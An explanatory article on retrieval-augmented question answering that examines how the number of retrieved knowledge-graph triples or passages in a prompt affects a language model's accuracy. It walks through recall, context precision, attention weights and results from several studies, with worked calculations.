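# Distraction by irrelevant context: how the number of retrieved facts affects a language model's accuracy and speed

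## Retrieved facts in a prompt

Distraction by irrelevant context is the loss of accuracy that can occur when a language model's input includes material irrelevant to the question. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it receives is called the prompt. Many question-answering systems retrieve facts from a database or text collection and add them to the prompt with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These facts can supply information that the model never learned or learned incorrectly. But the search also returns unhelpful facts, and accuracy can fall when a prompt contains many of them. The system's designer therefore has to choose K, the number of retrieved facts in the prompt.

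Without retrieved facts, a language model can answer only from its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights during training. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) reports that GPT-3, given only the question "Where did Alex Chilton die?", answered that he had died in a car accident in 1979. Chilton, a singer, died in New Orleans in 2010.

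### From the question to the prompt

The facts in this example come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple. Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, write a triple as (h, r, t), for head entity, relation and tail entity. Other authors call the three parts subject, relation and object. Baek and colleagues' source for Chilton was Wikidata, the free knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

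The system first finds the entity the question is about, a step called entity linking. This step can pick the wrong entity. For example, "Alex Chilton" is also the title of a song by the Replacements, and a system that links the question to the song will collect facts about the song instead of the person. Baek and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using the entity labels that come with their test questions.

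Next the system collects the triples in which the entity appears. For Chilton these cover his death, but also his birth, his occupations and so on. It then converts each triple to text, because the model reads only text. Baek and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to write the three parts in order, separated by commas. The same content can vary greatly in length between formats. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) wrote sets of 50 triples in seven formats. A set took 644 tokens on average as plain prose, or about 13 per triple. It took 2,383 in N-Triples, a data exchange format that spells out each entity as a web address, or about 48 per triple.

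The retriever, the component that ranks candidate facts by relevance, now has to choose among them. It usually works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a separate neural network computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The retriever embeds the question and every triple and scores each triple by its closeness to the question. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors q and t:

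cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

It then returns the K triples with the highest scores. Baek and colleagues used existing embedding models with no additional training. Li and colleagues trained a small network that scores each triple using its embeddings and its distance in the graph from the entity in the question.

For Chilton, the top triple gives the place of death, and the manner, cause and date of death follow in that order. With K = 1 the prompt, in shortened wording, is:

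```
Use the facts below to answer the question.
(Alex Chilton, place of death, New Orleans)
Where did Alex Chilton die?
```

With K = 4 it has three more lines. Baek and colleagues put the best-ranked triple nearest to the question, so the list runs from the lowest rank to the highest:

| Line of the prompt at K = 4 | What it is |
|---|---|
| Use the facts below to answer the question. | instruction |
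| (Alex Chilton, date of death, 17 March 2010) | hard distractor |
| (Alex Chilton, cause of death, myocardial infarction) | hard distractor |
| (Alex Chilton, manner of death, natural causes) | hard distractor |
| (Alex Chilton, place of death, New Orleans) | gold fact |
| Where did Alex Chilton die? | question |

A gold fact contains the correct answer or leads to it. A distractor is any fact in the prompt that does not help answer the question, and a hard distractor is one that closely resembles the question. The three distractors here are hard because they concern the same man and the same event. A triple giving Memphis as his birthplace would also be hard, and it would add a second city to the prompt. A triple about the location of a Korean university would be a distractor, but not a hard one.

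In the last step, generation, the reader (the language model that answers from the question and the facts) continues the prompt with an answer. Given these four facts, GPT-3 answered that Chilton died in New Orleans and added the date and the heart attack, which weren't needed to answer the question. These extra details came from the distractors, which did no harm in this case.

### Why more than one fact, and why not all of them

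If the retriever always put the gold fact first, K = 1 would do for a question like this one. It often does not. Baek and colleagues print the ranked triples for several questions from WebQSP, a set of short factual questions for testing systems of this kind. Three of those questions, together with the one about Chilton, look like this:

| What the question asks | Gold fact | Rank |
|---|---|---|
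| where Alex Chilton died | place of death, New Orleans | 1 |
| what George Wilson does for a living | occupation, American football player | 2 |
| which document James Madison wrote | notable work, Federalist Papers | 6 |
| where Tim Cook works | employer, Apple Inc. | 8 |

For Tim Cook, the retriever ranked four of his occupations and his place of birth above his employer. A person would not confuse these facts, but the embedding of "where does he work" is close to that of "occupation".

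Recall at K is the share of questions for which a gold fact is among the top K. For these four questions, recall at 1 is 1/4, recall at 4 is 2/4 and recall at 10 is 4/4. The four are hand-picked and make the retriever look better than it is. Over all 1,466 WebQSP questions that Baek and colleagues matched to Wikidata, the embedding model MPNet had a recall of 33% at K = 1, 64% at K = 10 and 71% at K = 30. The nine facts after the top one therefore raised recall much more than the next twenty did.

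Some questions need more than one gold fact. "In which state did Alex Chilton die?" requires the triple that gives New Orleans as his place of death and another that places New Orleans in Louisiana. Researchers call such questions multi-hop. In Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, Baek and colleagues could answer only 40% from triples attached directly to the entity in the question. Adding triples one step further away raised the share to 62%.

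Context precision is the share of the facts in the prompt that are relevant to the question. For the Chilton question, it is 1/1 at K = 1 and 1/4 at K = 4. For the Tim Cook question, it is 0/4 at K = 4 and 1/10 at K = 10. If a question has only one gold fact, context precision cannot exceed 1/K, even with a perfect retriever. As K grows, recall at K rises or stays level, while context precision mostly falls.

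Both measures depend on what counts as relevant, and papers define this differently. Baek and colleagues count a triple as correct if it contains the answer, so a triple recording that Chilton lived in New Orleans would count even when the question is where he died. Li and colleagues compute recall for each question as the share of its relevant triples that the retriever found, then average over the questions. Canedo starts from prompts of 50 triples and gives them a context precision of 1.00, because every triple concerns the neighbourhood of the question's entity. On average, only 23 of the 50 lie on the path to the answer, and counting only those as relevant would lower the context precision to about 0.46.

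Including every triple in the prompt would make recall as high as the graph allows, but the prompt could become very long. For 27% of WebQSP questions, Baek and colleagues found more than 1,000 triples attached to the entities in the question. At 13 tokens each, 1,000 triples take about 13,000 tokens, and they ran their T5 and T0 models with an input limit of 1,024. Li and colleagues normally give the reader 100 triples, which is 2.3% of the candidates on average, so their candidates also number in the thousands. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but the added facts would still take time to process, and most would be distractors.

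### Attention as a fixed total

A distractor can affect an answer because the model combines information from different tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, and each layer uses attention to update that vector with information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the attention-based design that today's large language models share.

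For each token, an attention layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, and divides the result by the square root of the key's length. This gives each of those tokens a score e. A function called softmax turns the n scores into weights:

α_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + exp(e_2) + … + exp(e_n))

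The update is then the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every weight is greater than zero, and the weights add up to 1. Adding a token therefore reduces the weight on the tokens already there.

For example, suppose that each fact were a single token, that the gold fact scored 2 and that every distractor scored 0. The gold fact would receive a weight of 0.71 with three distractors and 0.45 with nine. If the distractors were harder and scored 1, its weight would fall to 0.48 with three and 0.23 with nine. The gold fact still has the largest single weight in every case, so a smaller weight does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

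Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) turn the point into a general bound in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can have a weight above exp(δ)/n (for the form of softmax given here). With δ = 2 and 30 tokens, the ceiling is about 0.25. For a fixed δ, the largest possible weight keeps falling as n grows, but the bound does not show when this starts to matter.

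The weights also depend only on differences between scores. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, since they still sum to 1. When a prompt contains no gold fact, the layer therefore has to spread the full weight over tokens that do not help. Some newer designs add an empty slot that can absorb unused weight.

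A layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, which Vaswani and colleagues call heads (their model had eight per layer). Each head has its own queries, keys and softmax, so a fact with a small share of the attention in one head may have a large share in another. The instruction and the question also take up part of the total in each head.

### Two architectures

An encoder-decoder model processes the prompt with one network, the encoder, and generates the answer with another, the decoder. In the encoder, each token can draw on every other token of the prompt, before or after it. In the Chilton prompt, the vectors for "place of death" can therefore reflect the word "Where", although the question comes later. The decoder generates the answer one token at a time, drawing on the answer so far and, through a separate attention step, on the encoder's output for the whole prompt. The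 original Transformer, a translation system, had this form, as do T5 and T0, the models with the 1,024-token limit.

A decoder-only model uses one network both to process the prompt and to generate the answer, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The attention layer enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. GPT-3 is decoder-only, as is OPT, a freely available model that Baek and colleagues also tested. When such a model processes the Chilton prompt, the vectors for the four facts contain no information about the question, because the question comes after them. The model can therefore pick out the right fact only when it processes the question and answer tokens. It predicts the first token of the answer from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it.

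Generation has two stages, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the prompt before producing the first output token. A decoder-only model computes the keys and values of all prompt tokens in this stage and keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. In an encoder-decoder model, prefill is mainly the encoder's pass over the prompt. In decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a query for the newest token, scores the query against the stored keys, and adds that token's key and value to the cache.

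The balance between prefill and decoding varies widely with the task. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, built a decoder-only model that searches a collection of documents by reading all of it and writing out the four-digit code of the best match. Prefill processes up to a million tokens, and decoding takes four steps. By contrast, the Chilton prompt has only a few dozen tokens of facts, and its answer may be two words or a full sentence.

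Generation time, also called latency, is the time from sending the prompt to the end of the answer. It includes prefill and decoding but not retrieval, which finishes before the prompt is built.

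## How accuracy rises and falls as facts are added

Recall at K never falls as K grows, but accuracy, the share of questions that the reader answers correctly, can fall. In 2023, Baek and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on K by giving the same readers the same questions with different numbers of triples. Accuracy rose as the first few triples were added, and for some readers it dropped once the prompt held more than ten.

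### Ten triples against none

Baek and colleagues named their method KAPING, for Knowledge-Augmented language model PromptING. It produced the Chilton prompt, and most of the experiments used it with K = 10.

The questions came from three test sets. Two are versions of WebQSP, one with 1,582 questions and answers in Freebase (an outdated knowledge graph) and the other with 1,466 questions and answers in Wikidata. The third set, from Mintaka, has 2,814 questions. Eleven models from 2022 or earlier, with 0.8 billion to 175 billion weights, answered the questions. They were T5, T0, OPT and GPT-3 in several sizes, and AlexaTM, an encoder-decoder model like T5 and T0.

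An answer counted as correct if it contained the right entity's name or an alternative name listed in the graph, such as "The Bard" for William Shakespeare. The usual stricter test, exact match, requires the whole answer to equal the expected string. Most of these readers reply in sentences, so exact match would mark an answer like "Alex Chilton died on March 17, 2010 in New Orleans" as wrong. The containment test can be too lenient, because an answer that names three cities passes if one of them is right. Baek and colleagues therefore also judged 30 answers per reader by hand. Fully correct answers rose from 7 to 17 for the T0 model with 3 billion weights (3B) and from 22 to 26 for the 175B GPT-3, so lenient scoring does not explain the gain.

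The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eleven readers, for the top ten triples and four alternatives: no facts, ten random triples about the same entity, ten triples whose relations are the most common in the graph, and background knowledge that the reader generated itself beforehand.

| Added to the prompt | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 29.55 | 32.85 | 26.16 |
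| the reader's own generated knowledge | 22.67 | 26.42 | 22.41 |
| triples with the most common relations | 33.48 | 34.83 | 27.95 |
| random triples about the entity | 37.22 | 38.27 | 28.22 |
| top ten triples (KAPING) | 47.94 | 50.69 | 32.27 |

On WebQSP with Wikidata, ten well-chosen triples raised average accuracy by almost 18 points. Ten random triples raised it by 5 points, because they happened to include the answer for 23% of the questions. Knowledge generated by the model lowered accuracy. It comes from the same weights as the answer, so it can add errors but cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

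The gain on Mintaka was only 6 points, largely because the retriever did worse there. Its recall at 10 was 25%, compared with 64% on WebQSP with Wikidata. KAPING helped on every type of Mintaka question except comparisons, such as whether LeBron James or Steph Curry has won more most-valuable-player awards. Comparisons need facts about two people, and random or common triples worked better for them than the ten highest-ranked ones.

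The averages also conceal large differences between readers. These are four of them on WebQSP with Wikidata:

| Reader | No facts | Ten random triples | Top ten triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 23.94 | 37.24 | 49.52 |
| OPT 13B | 32.40 | 38.27 | 51.57 |
| T0 11B | 44.20 | 47.68 | 58.73 |
| GPT-3 175B | 67.60 | 60.64 | 69.58 |

With the top ten triples, the small OPT model came within about 2 points of one nearly five times its size. GPT-3 175B, which could already answer two thirds of the questions from its parametric knowledge, gained only 2 points with the top ten triples and lost 7 with random ones. Irrelevant facts can do more harm to a model with more parametric knowledge, because they can lead it to abandon answers it would otherwise have got right.

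Small differences between these scores are hard to interpret because Baek and colleagues ran each model once and reported the better result from two wordings of the question. The wording greatly affected some models' scores. Given the top ten triples, T5 11B scored 35.47 with one wording and 20.12 with the other.

### More than ten triples

They then varied K from 0 to 30 for several of the OPT, T0 and GPT-3 models. Most reached their highest accuracy at K = 5 or K = 10. At 15 and 30 triples the accuracy of the OPT models fell sharply. Baek and colleagues suggested that a large volume of irrelevant triples distracts some models, which then fail to pick out the answer. T0 and GPT-3 did not show a comparable collapse, so even this one experiment gives no single curve for all readers. (The order of the triples also mattered for OPT, which a later section covers.)

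The researchers separated the questions whose retrieved triples contained the answer from those whose triples did not. When the answer was included, GPT-3 6.7B did much better with the triples than without them. When it was not, the model did worse than it had with no facts at all, because it relied on unhelpful facts in place of some of its parametric knowledge.

Part of this comes from the instruction. The KAPING prompt introduces the triples as meaningful for answering the question, which is false whenever retrieval has failed. Baek and colleagues changed the wording so that the triples "might be" meaningful, and measured GPT-3 175B again:

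| Wording of the instruction | Accuracy when the triples contain the answer | Accuracy when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| the triples are meaningful | 74.16 | 42.80 |
| the triples might be meaningful | 72.91 | 51.38 |

The cautious wording lowered accuracy by about 1 point when retrieval had succeeded and raised it by almost 9 points when retrieval had failed. On these figures, it gives higher overall accuracy unless recall exceeds about 87%, which none of their retrievers reached even with 30 triples.

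Li and colleagues found the same loss with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), while evaluating their system, SubgraphRAG. They scored an answer as a hit if it contained at least one correct entity. On WebQSP, the model's hit rate fell from 51.90% with no triples to 33.54% with random triples, none of which contained an answer. On CWQ, a set of more complex questions about Freebase, it fell from 32.34% to 22.71%. Their prompt tells the model to answer based on the triples, so this loss, too, may be partly due to the instruction.

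Worked examples in the prompt can also add irrelevant facts. Baek and colleagues put one or three solved questions, each with its own triples, before the real question. T0 11B fell from 58.73 with no examples to 48.70 with one and 43.45 with three, and T5 3B fell from 40.38 to 10.16 with three. OPT 6.7B lost only 3 points. T0 also lost accuracy when the examples had no triples (from 44.20 to 37.38 with three), so the extra facts explain only part of the drop.

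### Why the curve has a peak

Accuracy at a given K depends on how often a gold fact reaches the prompt and on how well the reader does with and without one. Let r(K) be recall at K. Let a1(K) be the reader's accuracy on the questions that have a gold fact among the top K, and a0(K) its accuracy on the questions that have none. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of question is:

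Acc(K) = r(K)·a1(K) + (1 − r(K))·a0(K)

This is true by definition for any reader and retriever. It separates the retriever's contribution, r, from the reader's, a1 and a0. If a1 and a0 stayed the same for every K, and a1 were larger, accuracy would rise and level off with recall, and would never fall. So if accuracy rises and then falls, a1 or a0 has dropped as the prompt grew.

The recall figures for WebQSP with Wikidata show how much of a drop it takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader gets 80% of the questions right with a gold fact and 25% without one. At K = 10 recall is 0.6439, so

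Acc(10) = 0.6439 × 0.80 + 0.3561 × 0.25 = 0.604

At K = 30 recall is 0.7067. If a1 and a0 have not changed,

Acc(30) = 0.7067 × 0.80 + 0.2933 × 0.25 = 0.639

The twenty extra triples add 3.5 points to overall accuracy if a1, the reader's accuracy when the prompt contains a gold fact, stays the same. But they also appear in the prompt for every question that has a gold fact, 71% of the total, and may lower a1. If a1 falls by d, overall accuracy falls by 0.7067 × d, so the gain disappears when d = 0.035 / 0.7067, or about 5 points. A reader whose accuracy with a gold fact falls from 80% to 75% does no better with 30 triples than with 10.

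The same calculation for the step from one triple to ten gives a very different margin:

| K | Recall | Accuracy if a1 = 0.80 and a0 = 0.25 throughout | Gain over the row above | Fall in a1 that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.36% | 43.3% | | |
| 10 | 64.39% | 60.4% | 17.1 points | 26.5 points |
| 30 | 70.67% | 63.9% | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |

When the number of retrieved triples rises from 1 to 10, the reader could lose a quarter of its accuracy in absolute terms without lowering overall accuracy. This is why accuracy rises and then falls even when the loss from distractors is mild and steady. At first, the gain in recall is far larger than the loss. The gain then shrinks because the retriever has already found most of the gold facts it will find, while the loss applies to a growing share of the questions.

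Going from K to a larger K′, the fall in a1 that cancels the gain is

d = (r(K′) − r(K)) · (a1 − a0) / r(K′)

The margin is small when recall has nearly stopped rising. With the same illustrative a1 and a0, going from 10 to 30 triples leaves a margin of 3.3 points on WebQSP with Freebase, where recall rises only from 60.56% to 64.48%. On Mintaka, where recall rises from 25.44% to 35.43%, the margin is 15.5 points. A set of questions on which the retriever often fails can therefore justify a larger K than an easier set.

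The margin is also thin when the reader does nearly as well without a gold fact as with one. If GPT-3 175B's measured 74.16% and 42.80% replace the illustrative values, and the WebQSP recall on Wikidata stays the same, the margin from 10 to 30 triples shrinks to 2.8 points. This is a rough guide, because Baek and colleagues do not name the test set behind those two figures. If the added triples lower a0 and a1 by the same amount, a fall of 3.5 points in each cancels the gain in the original example.

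A fall in a1(K) does not by itself show distraction, because a1(K) covers different questions at different values of K. The Tim Cook question, whose gold fact has rank 8, counts towards a0 at K = 5 and towards a1 at K = 10. Questions whose gold fact ranks low may also be harder in other ways, for instance because they use unusual wording. If, at K = 30, the reader still gets 80% of the questions whose gold fact ranks in the top 10 right, but only 50% of those whose gold fact ranks between 11 and 30, a1 falls from 80% to 77.3%. Yet the extra triples have not turned any correct answer into a wrong one, and overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. To show distraction, an experimenter has to follow the same questions as K changes, or keep the gold fact in place and add only distractors.

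Errors earlier in the system reduce accuracy by lowering r. When Baek and colleagues replaced Mintaka's entity labels with the output of an entity-linking program, the share of questions answerable from the collected triples fell from 40% to 22%. With ten triples, OPT 2.7B's score fell from 32.94 to 26.87, still above the 19.76 it scored without facts. Changing K cannot recover this loss, because the gold fact is not among the candidates.

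### How the peak depends on the reader

Li and colleagues gave two 2024 reader models increasing numbers of triples from the same retriever. As the number grew, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell significantly, while that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose. Recall was identical for both, so the difference must come from a1 and a0. Li and colleagues concluded that designers should match the number of triples to the reader's capacity and the computing budget.

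The published scores for GPT-4o-mini also cover 100, 200 and 500 triples, and these results complicate the pattern. The table covers the CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph. Many of these questions have several correct answers, and the reader model returns a list.

| Score for GPT-4o-mini | 100 triples | 200 triples | 500 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit: at least one correct answer in the list | 70.01 | 71.45 | 72.82 |
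| Macro-F1: quality of the list, averaged over questions | 61.13 | 61.58 | 62.18 |
| Micro-F1: quality of all listed answers pooled together | 58.86 | 57.47 | 56.86 |
| Truthfulness score: a wrong answer costs more than a missing one | 64.20 | 63.66 | 62.77 |

F1 combines the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that appear in the list. With five times as many triples, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to name a correct answer, but its answers got worse by the two lower measures. GPT-4o, the larger model, followed the same pattern from 100 to 200 triples: its hit rate rose from 73.91 to 75.14, while its micro-F1 fell from 63.18 to 61.30. Whether a model improves with more facts therefore depends partly on the score used. A containment test such as the one in the KAPING experiments resembles the hit rate, which favours a larger K. For a system in which a wrong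 answer does real damage, the same data would support a lower K.

These changes are all small, 1 to 3 points for a fivefold increase in triples, whereas OPT's accuracy falls sharply at K = 15.

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, also found a nearly flat curve for triples, in a test that isolates a1. They included the chain of triples that leads to the answer in every prompt and attached varying numbers of randomly chosen neighbours to the entities on the chain. In the largest version, each entity gains two neighbours and each of those gains two more, which makes up to 18 additional triples for a chain of three entities. They tested ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, on 2,000 questions from each of two large collections and 64 from a third.

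Exact-match accuracy fell only slightly as the number of surrounding triples grew. The format had a larger effect. The reader models did best with plain triples in random order and worse when a program had turned the same triples into fluent sentences.

Dai and colleagues' result is a counterexample to the idea that 15 or 20 extra triples must hurt accuracy, though the random neighbours they added are less likely to be hard distractors than the triples a retriever picks. Their experiment also includes the whole answer chain every time, so it cannot show what happens to a0.

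### How the peak depends on the retriever

With a strong retriever, recall stops rising early as K increases, so the best K should be small. A weak retriever ranks gold facts lower, so increasing K continues to add them. Experiments that vary the retriever while keeping the same reader support this.

In the most recent study, *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (April 2026) built a question-answering system small enough to run on a phone. The language models that read the passages and answered were SmolLM2, with 135 million weights, and Gemma 3, with 1 billion. The facts were Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, and the questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA. They varied K from 1 to 5 and compared several retrievers. BM25, the weakest, is a formula from the 1990s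 that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. ColBERT compares the question and the passage using many embeddings for each, instead of one. Their own model, ECG, retrieves passages and also compresses each one into a few vectors for the reader.

On Natural Questions, accuracy with BM25 kept improving up to five passages. With ColBERT, it peaked at about three passages and then declined gradually. With ECG as the retriever, it peaked at one or two, both for ECG's own reader and for a standard reader that received the passages as text, so the compression does not explain the early peak.

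The cleanest numbers are for the small ECG reader on passages from two different retrievers. Scores are the proportion of exact matches.

| Questions | Retriever | Score at K = 1 | Best score | K at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | ColBERT | 0.297 | 0.333 | 4 |
| Natural Questions | ECG | 0.343 | 0.343 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | ColBERT | 0.485 | 0.518 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | ECG | 0.515 | 0.518 | 2 |

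On TriviaQA, ECG and ColBERT reached the same best score, but ColBERT needed one more passage. On Natural Questions, ColBERT with up to five passages never matched ECG with one. Adding facts can make up for a weaker ranking, but does not always do so.

Killingback and colleagues also trained faulty versions of ECG in order to see which parts of the training mattered. One of them illustrates the effect in an extreme form. Its scores on Natural Questions appear below next to those of the normal model:

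| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 0.343 | 0.338 | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.293 |
| ECG with an unsuitable training setting | 0.077 | 0.219 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The authors suspect that the faulty model ranks certain passages at the top whatever the question, pushing the relevant ones down. Someone would choose a K of 1 after testing only the normal model, but 5 or more after testing only the faulty one.

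The ECG reader reached its best score with ColBERT passages at K = 4, although it was trained on only one to three passages at a time, so the training range did not fix the point at which its accuracy began to decline. The readers' small size is a stronger objection to generalizing from these results. Killingback and colleagues chose very small readers for devices with little memory, and a decline at three passages in a model with 135 million weights is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

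The SubgraphRAG results show the same dependence at a much larger scale. Li and colleagues tested two versions of their retriever on CWQ questions, one trained on CWQ and the other on WebQSP. With 100 triples, the CWQ-trained retriever found 91% of the answer entities and the WebQSP-trained one found 77%. Increasing the number of triples from 100 to 500 raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 by 1.3 points with the CWQ-trained retriever (54.13 to 55.41) and by 5.6 points with the WebQSP-trained one (44.69 to 50.30). GPT-4o gained 7.6 points with the WebQSP-trained retriever. The extra triples recovered much of the accuracy lost to poorer ranking, though GPT-4o-mini still did worse with 500 triples from the WebQSP-trained retriever than with 100 from the CWQ-trained one.

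### The curve for passages

Much of the evidence on K comes from text passages rather than triples. A 100-token passage takes up about as much room as eight triples, and most of its words are usually irrelevant to the question, even when it contains the answer. The accuracy curves for passages and triples still look similar.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how accuracy changes as an ordinary retriever supplies more passages. It used questions from the Natural Questions dataset whose answers fill a paragraph, and Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. A response counted as correct if it contained a correct answer. The retriever's recall was still rising at 50 passages, but the models' accuracy had almost stopped improving at 20. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 1 point for Claude 1.3.

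*Lost in the Middle* also reports accuracy with no passages, where the model relies on its parametric knowledge, and with only the passage that contains the answer, which is what a perfect retriever would return at K = 1. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly in the first case and 88.3% in the second. Claude 1.3 answered 48.3% and 76.1%. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had kept to those two accuracies at every K, each extra point of recall would have added about a third of a point of accuracy, and a gain of 1.5 points would correspond to a rise in recall of just under 5 points. Any larger rise in recall would mean that the longer prompt was already lowering a1 (accuracy when the answer is retrieved) or a0 (accuracy when it is not). Thirty extra passages, up to 3,000 tokens, raised accuracy only slightly, but they did not lower it for either model.

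A year later, two groups reported a fall in accuracy. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models that accept long prompts, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on Natural Questions. It used two retrievers, the embedding model e5 (recall of 0.90 at K = 40) and BM25 (0.73). With e5, every language model's accuracy rose at first as K increased, then either dropped sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell a little at the end.

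Accuracy declined more with e5 than with BM25, even though e5 is the stronger retriever and had higher context precision at a given K. As with ColBERT and BM25 on the phone, recall with e5 is close to its limit early, so additional passages bring little. That is only part of the explanation, because under the formula it would flatten the curve but not lower it. The passages that e5 adds must also lower a1 or a0. Jin and colleagues argue that these passages are harder distractors than BM25's, because a better retriever returns wrong passages that resemble the question more closely. They tested this directly with a fixed gold passage, an experiment that bears on which facts distract a model.

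They also plotted accuracy against recall for Gemma 2 9B and found accuracy below recall at every K with both retrievers. They took this as a sign that irrelevant passages mislead the reader, but the decline in accuracy as K grows is better evidence. Accuracy can fall below recall even without distractors, because a reader can fail when given only the gold passage, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on about 12% of the questions in the test by Liu and colleagues. Accuracy above recall doesn't prove that a reader resists distraction either. GPT-3 175B scored 69.58% with ten triples, when recall was 64.39%, because it already knew many of the other answers.

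Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024), in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, found the same rise and fall in accuracy with much longer prompts. They used two sets of questions about long texts, which average about 150,000 words in one set and 143,000 in the other. They cut each text into chunks of 128 tokens, retrieved the chunks most similar to the question, and put them back in their original order instead of sorting them by relevance. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 16,000 tokens of chunks on both sets. Llama 3.1 70B did best with 48,000 on the free-answer questions and 32,000 on the multiple-choice ones. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju suggest that the larger model is better at telling relevant chunks from irrelevant ones, which would agree with the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on triples.

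For the 70B model they report these scores:

| Text in the prompt | Chunks | Free answers (F1) | Multiple choice (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 128 | 44.43 | 84.72 |
| 24,000 tokens | 192 | 45.45 | 88.65 |
| 48,000 tokens | 384 | 47.25 | 85.59 |
| 117,000 tokens, without retrieval | | 34.26 | 71.62 |

The large drop in the last row may reflect missing facts (a loss in r) as well as distraction (a loss in a1). A prompt of 117,000 tokens cannot hold a text of 150,000 words, so for many questions it may have lacked the passage with the answer. The differences between the other rows are smaller and come from few questions. For example, the gap between 24,000 and 48,000 tokens is about seven of the 224 multiple-choice questions.

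The order of the chunks mattered more than moderate changes in their number. With 128 chunks, the 70B model's F1 was 38.40 when they were sorted by relevance and 44.43 when they were in their original order. With 192 chunks, multiple-choice accuracy was 81.22 sorted by relevance and 88.65 in the original order. The original order had only a slight advantage when Yu and colleagues retrieved eight chunks. A designer who changes the order has to measure accuracy at different numbers of chunks again, because the best number may have changed.

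The large reader models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2025 models in the on-device study are small by design. The older results therefore do not establish the best K for a current large model. For triples, it is unclear even whether adding facts helps or hurts accuracy, since a 2026 test, discussed in the next section, found that the number of facts had no effect.

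## How to test whether extra facts really hurt

Accuracy can fall as K grows for reasons other than distraction. Harder questions may get the prompts with more facts, the instruction may change together with the facts, or the scoring rule may treat short and long answers differently. Canedo's September 2026 study contains examples of all three. It found no measurable harm from extra triples as long as the prompt kept the triples that lead to the answer. Two of its early comparisons appeared to show large effects, but Canedo traced both to how the comparison was set up.

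### Extra triples with the answer path in place

The study used 125 questions about Wikidata entities. Of these, 82 come from the LC-QuAD 2.0 collection and need one or two steps through the graph. The other 43 come from QALD, a series of question-answering contests, and need three or more steps. Six models from three companies answered them: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The 16 experiments produced 30,841 answers.

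Canedo built the prompts without a retriever. Each question comes with a database query that returns its answer, and Canedo used the query to find the answer path, the triples between the question's entity and the answer. Canedo then added other triples about nearby entities until the prompt held 50, of which the answer path made up 23 on average. Because the path was always present, the experiments mostly measure a1, the reader's accuracy when retrieval has succeeded.

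The main score is F1, computed here on the words of an answer instead of on a list of answers. A second score, evidence faithfulness, is the share of a model's cited triples that match triples in the prompt.

In the precision sweep, every prompt held 50 triples. Canedo left the answer path alone and replaced a growing share of the other triples with triples from a different question. Four of the six models took part:

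| Other triples replaced | F1 | Evidence faithfulness | Context precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.579 | 0.914 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 | 0.73 |
| all | 0.583 | 0.888 | 0.51 |

Before rounding, F1 changed by +0.003 from the first row to the last. Canedo resampled the questions many times to compute a 95% interval of −0.019 to +0.031. The models could not answer 48 of the questions at all without facts, so answers from memory could not hide an effect there. On those questions, F1 changed by +0.015 (−0.035 to +0.066).

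About 27 of the 50 triples are distractors in every row. Across rows, these distractors change only from facts in the question's own neighbourhood to facts in another question's. Facts about the question's own entities are usually the harder distractors, so if they had misled the models, replacing them with unrelated facts should have raised F1. The interval is consistent with a rise of up to about 3 points. The sweep therefore compares two kinds of distractor, and comparing distractors with none requires a different experiment.

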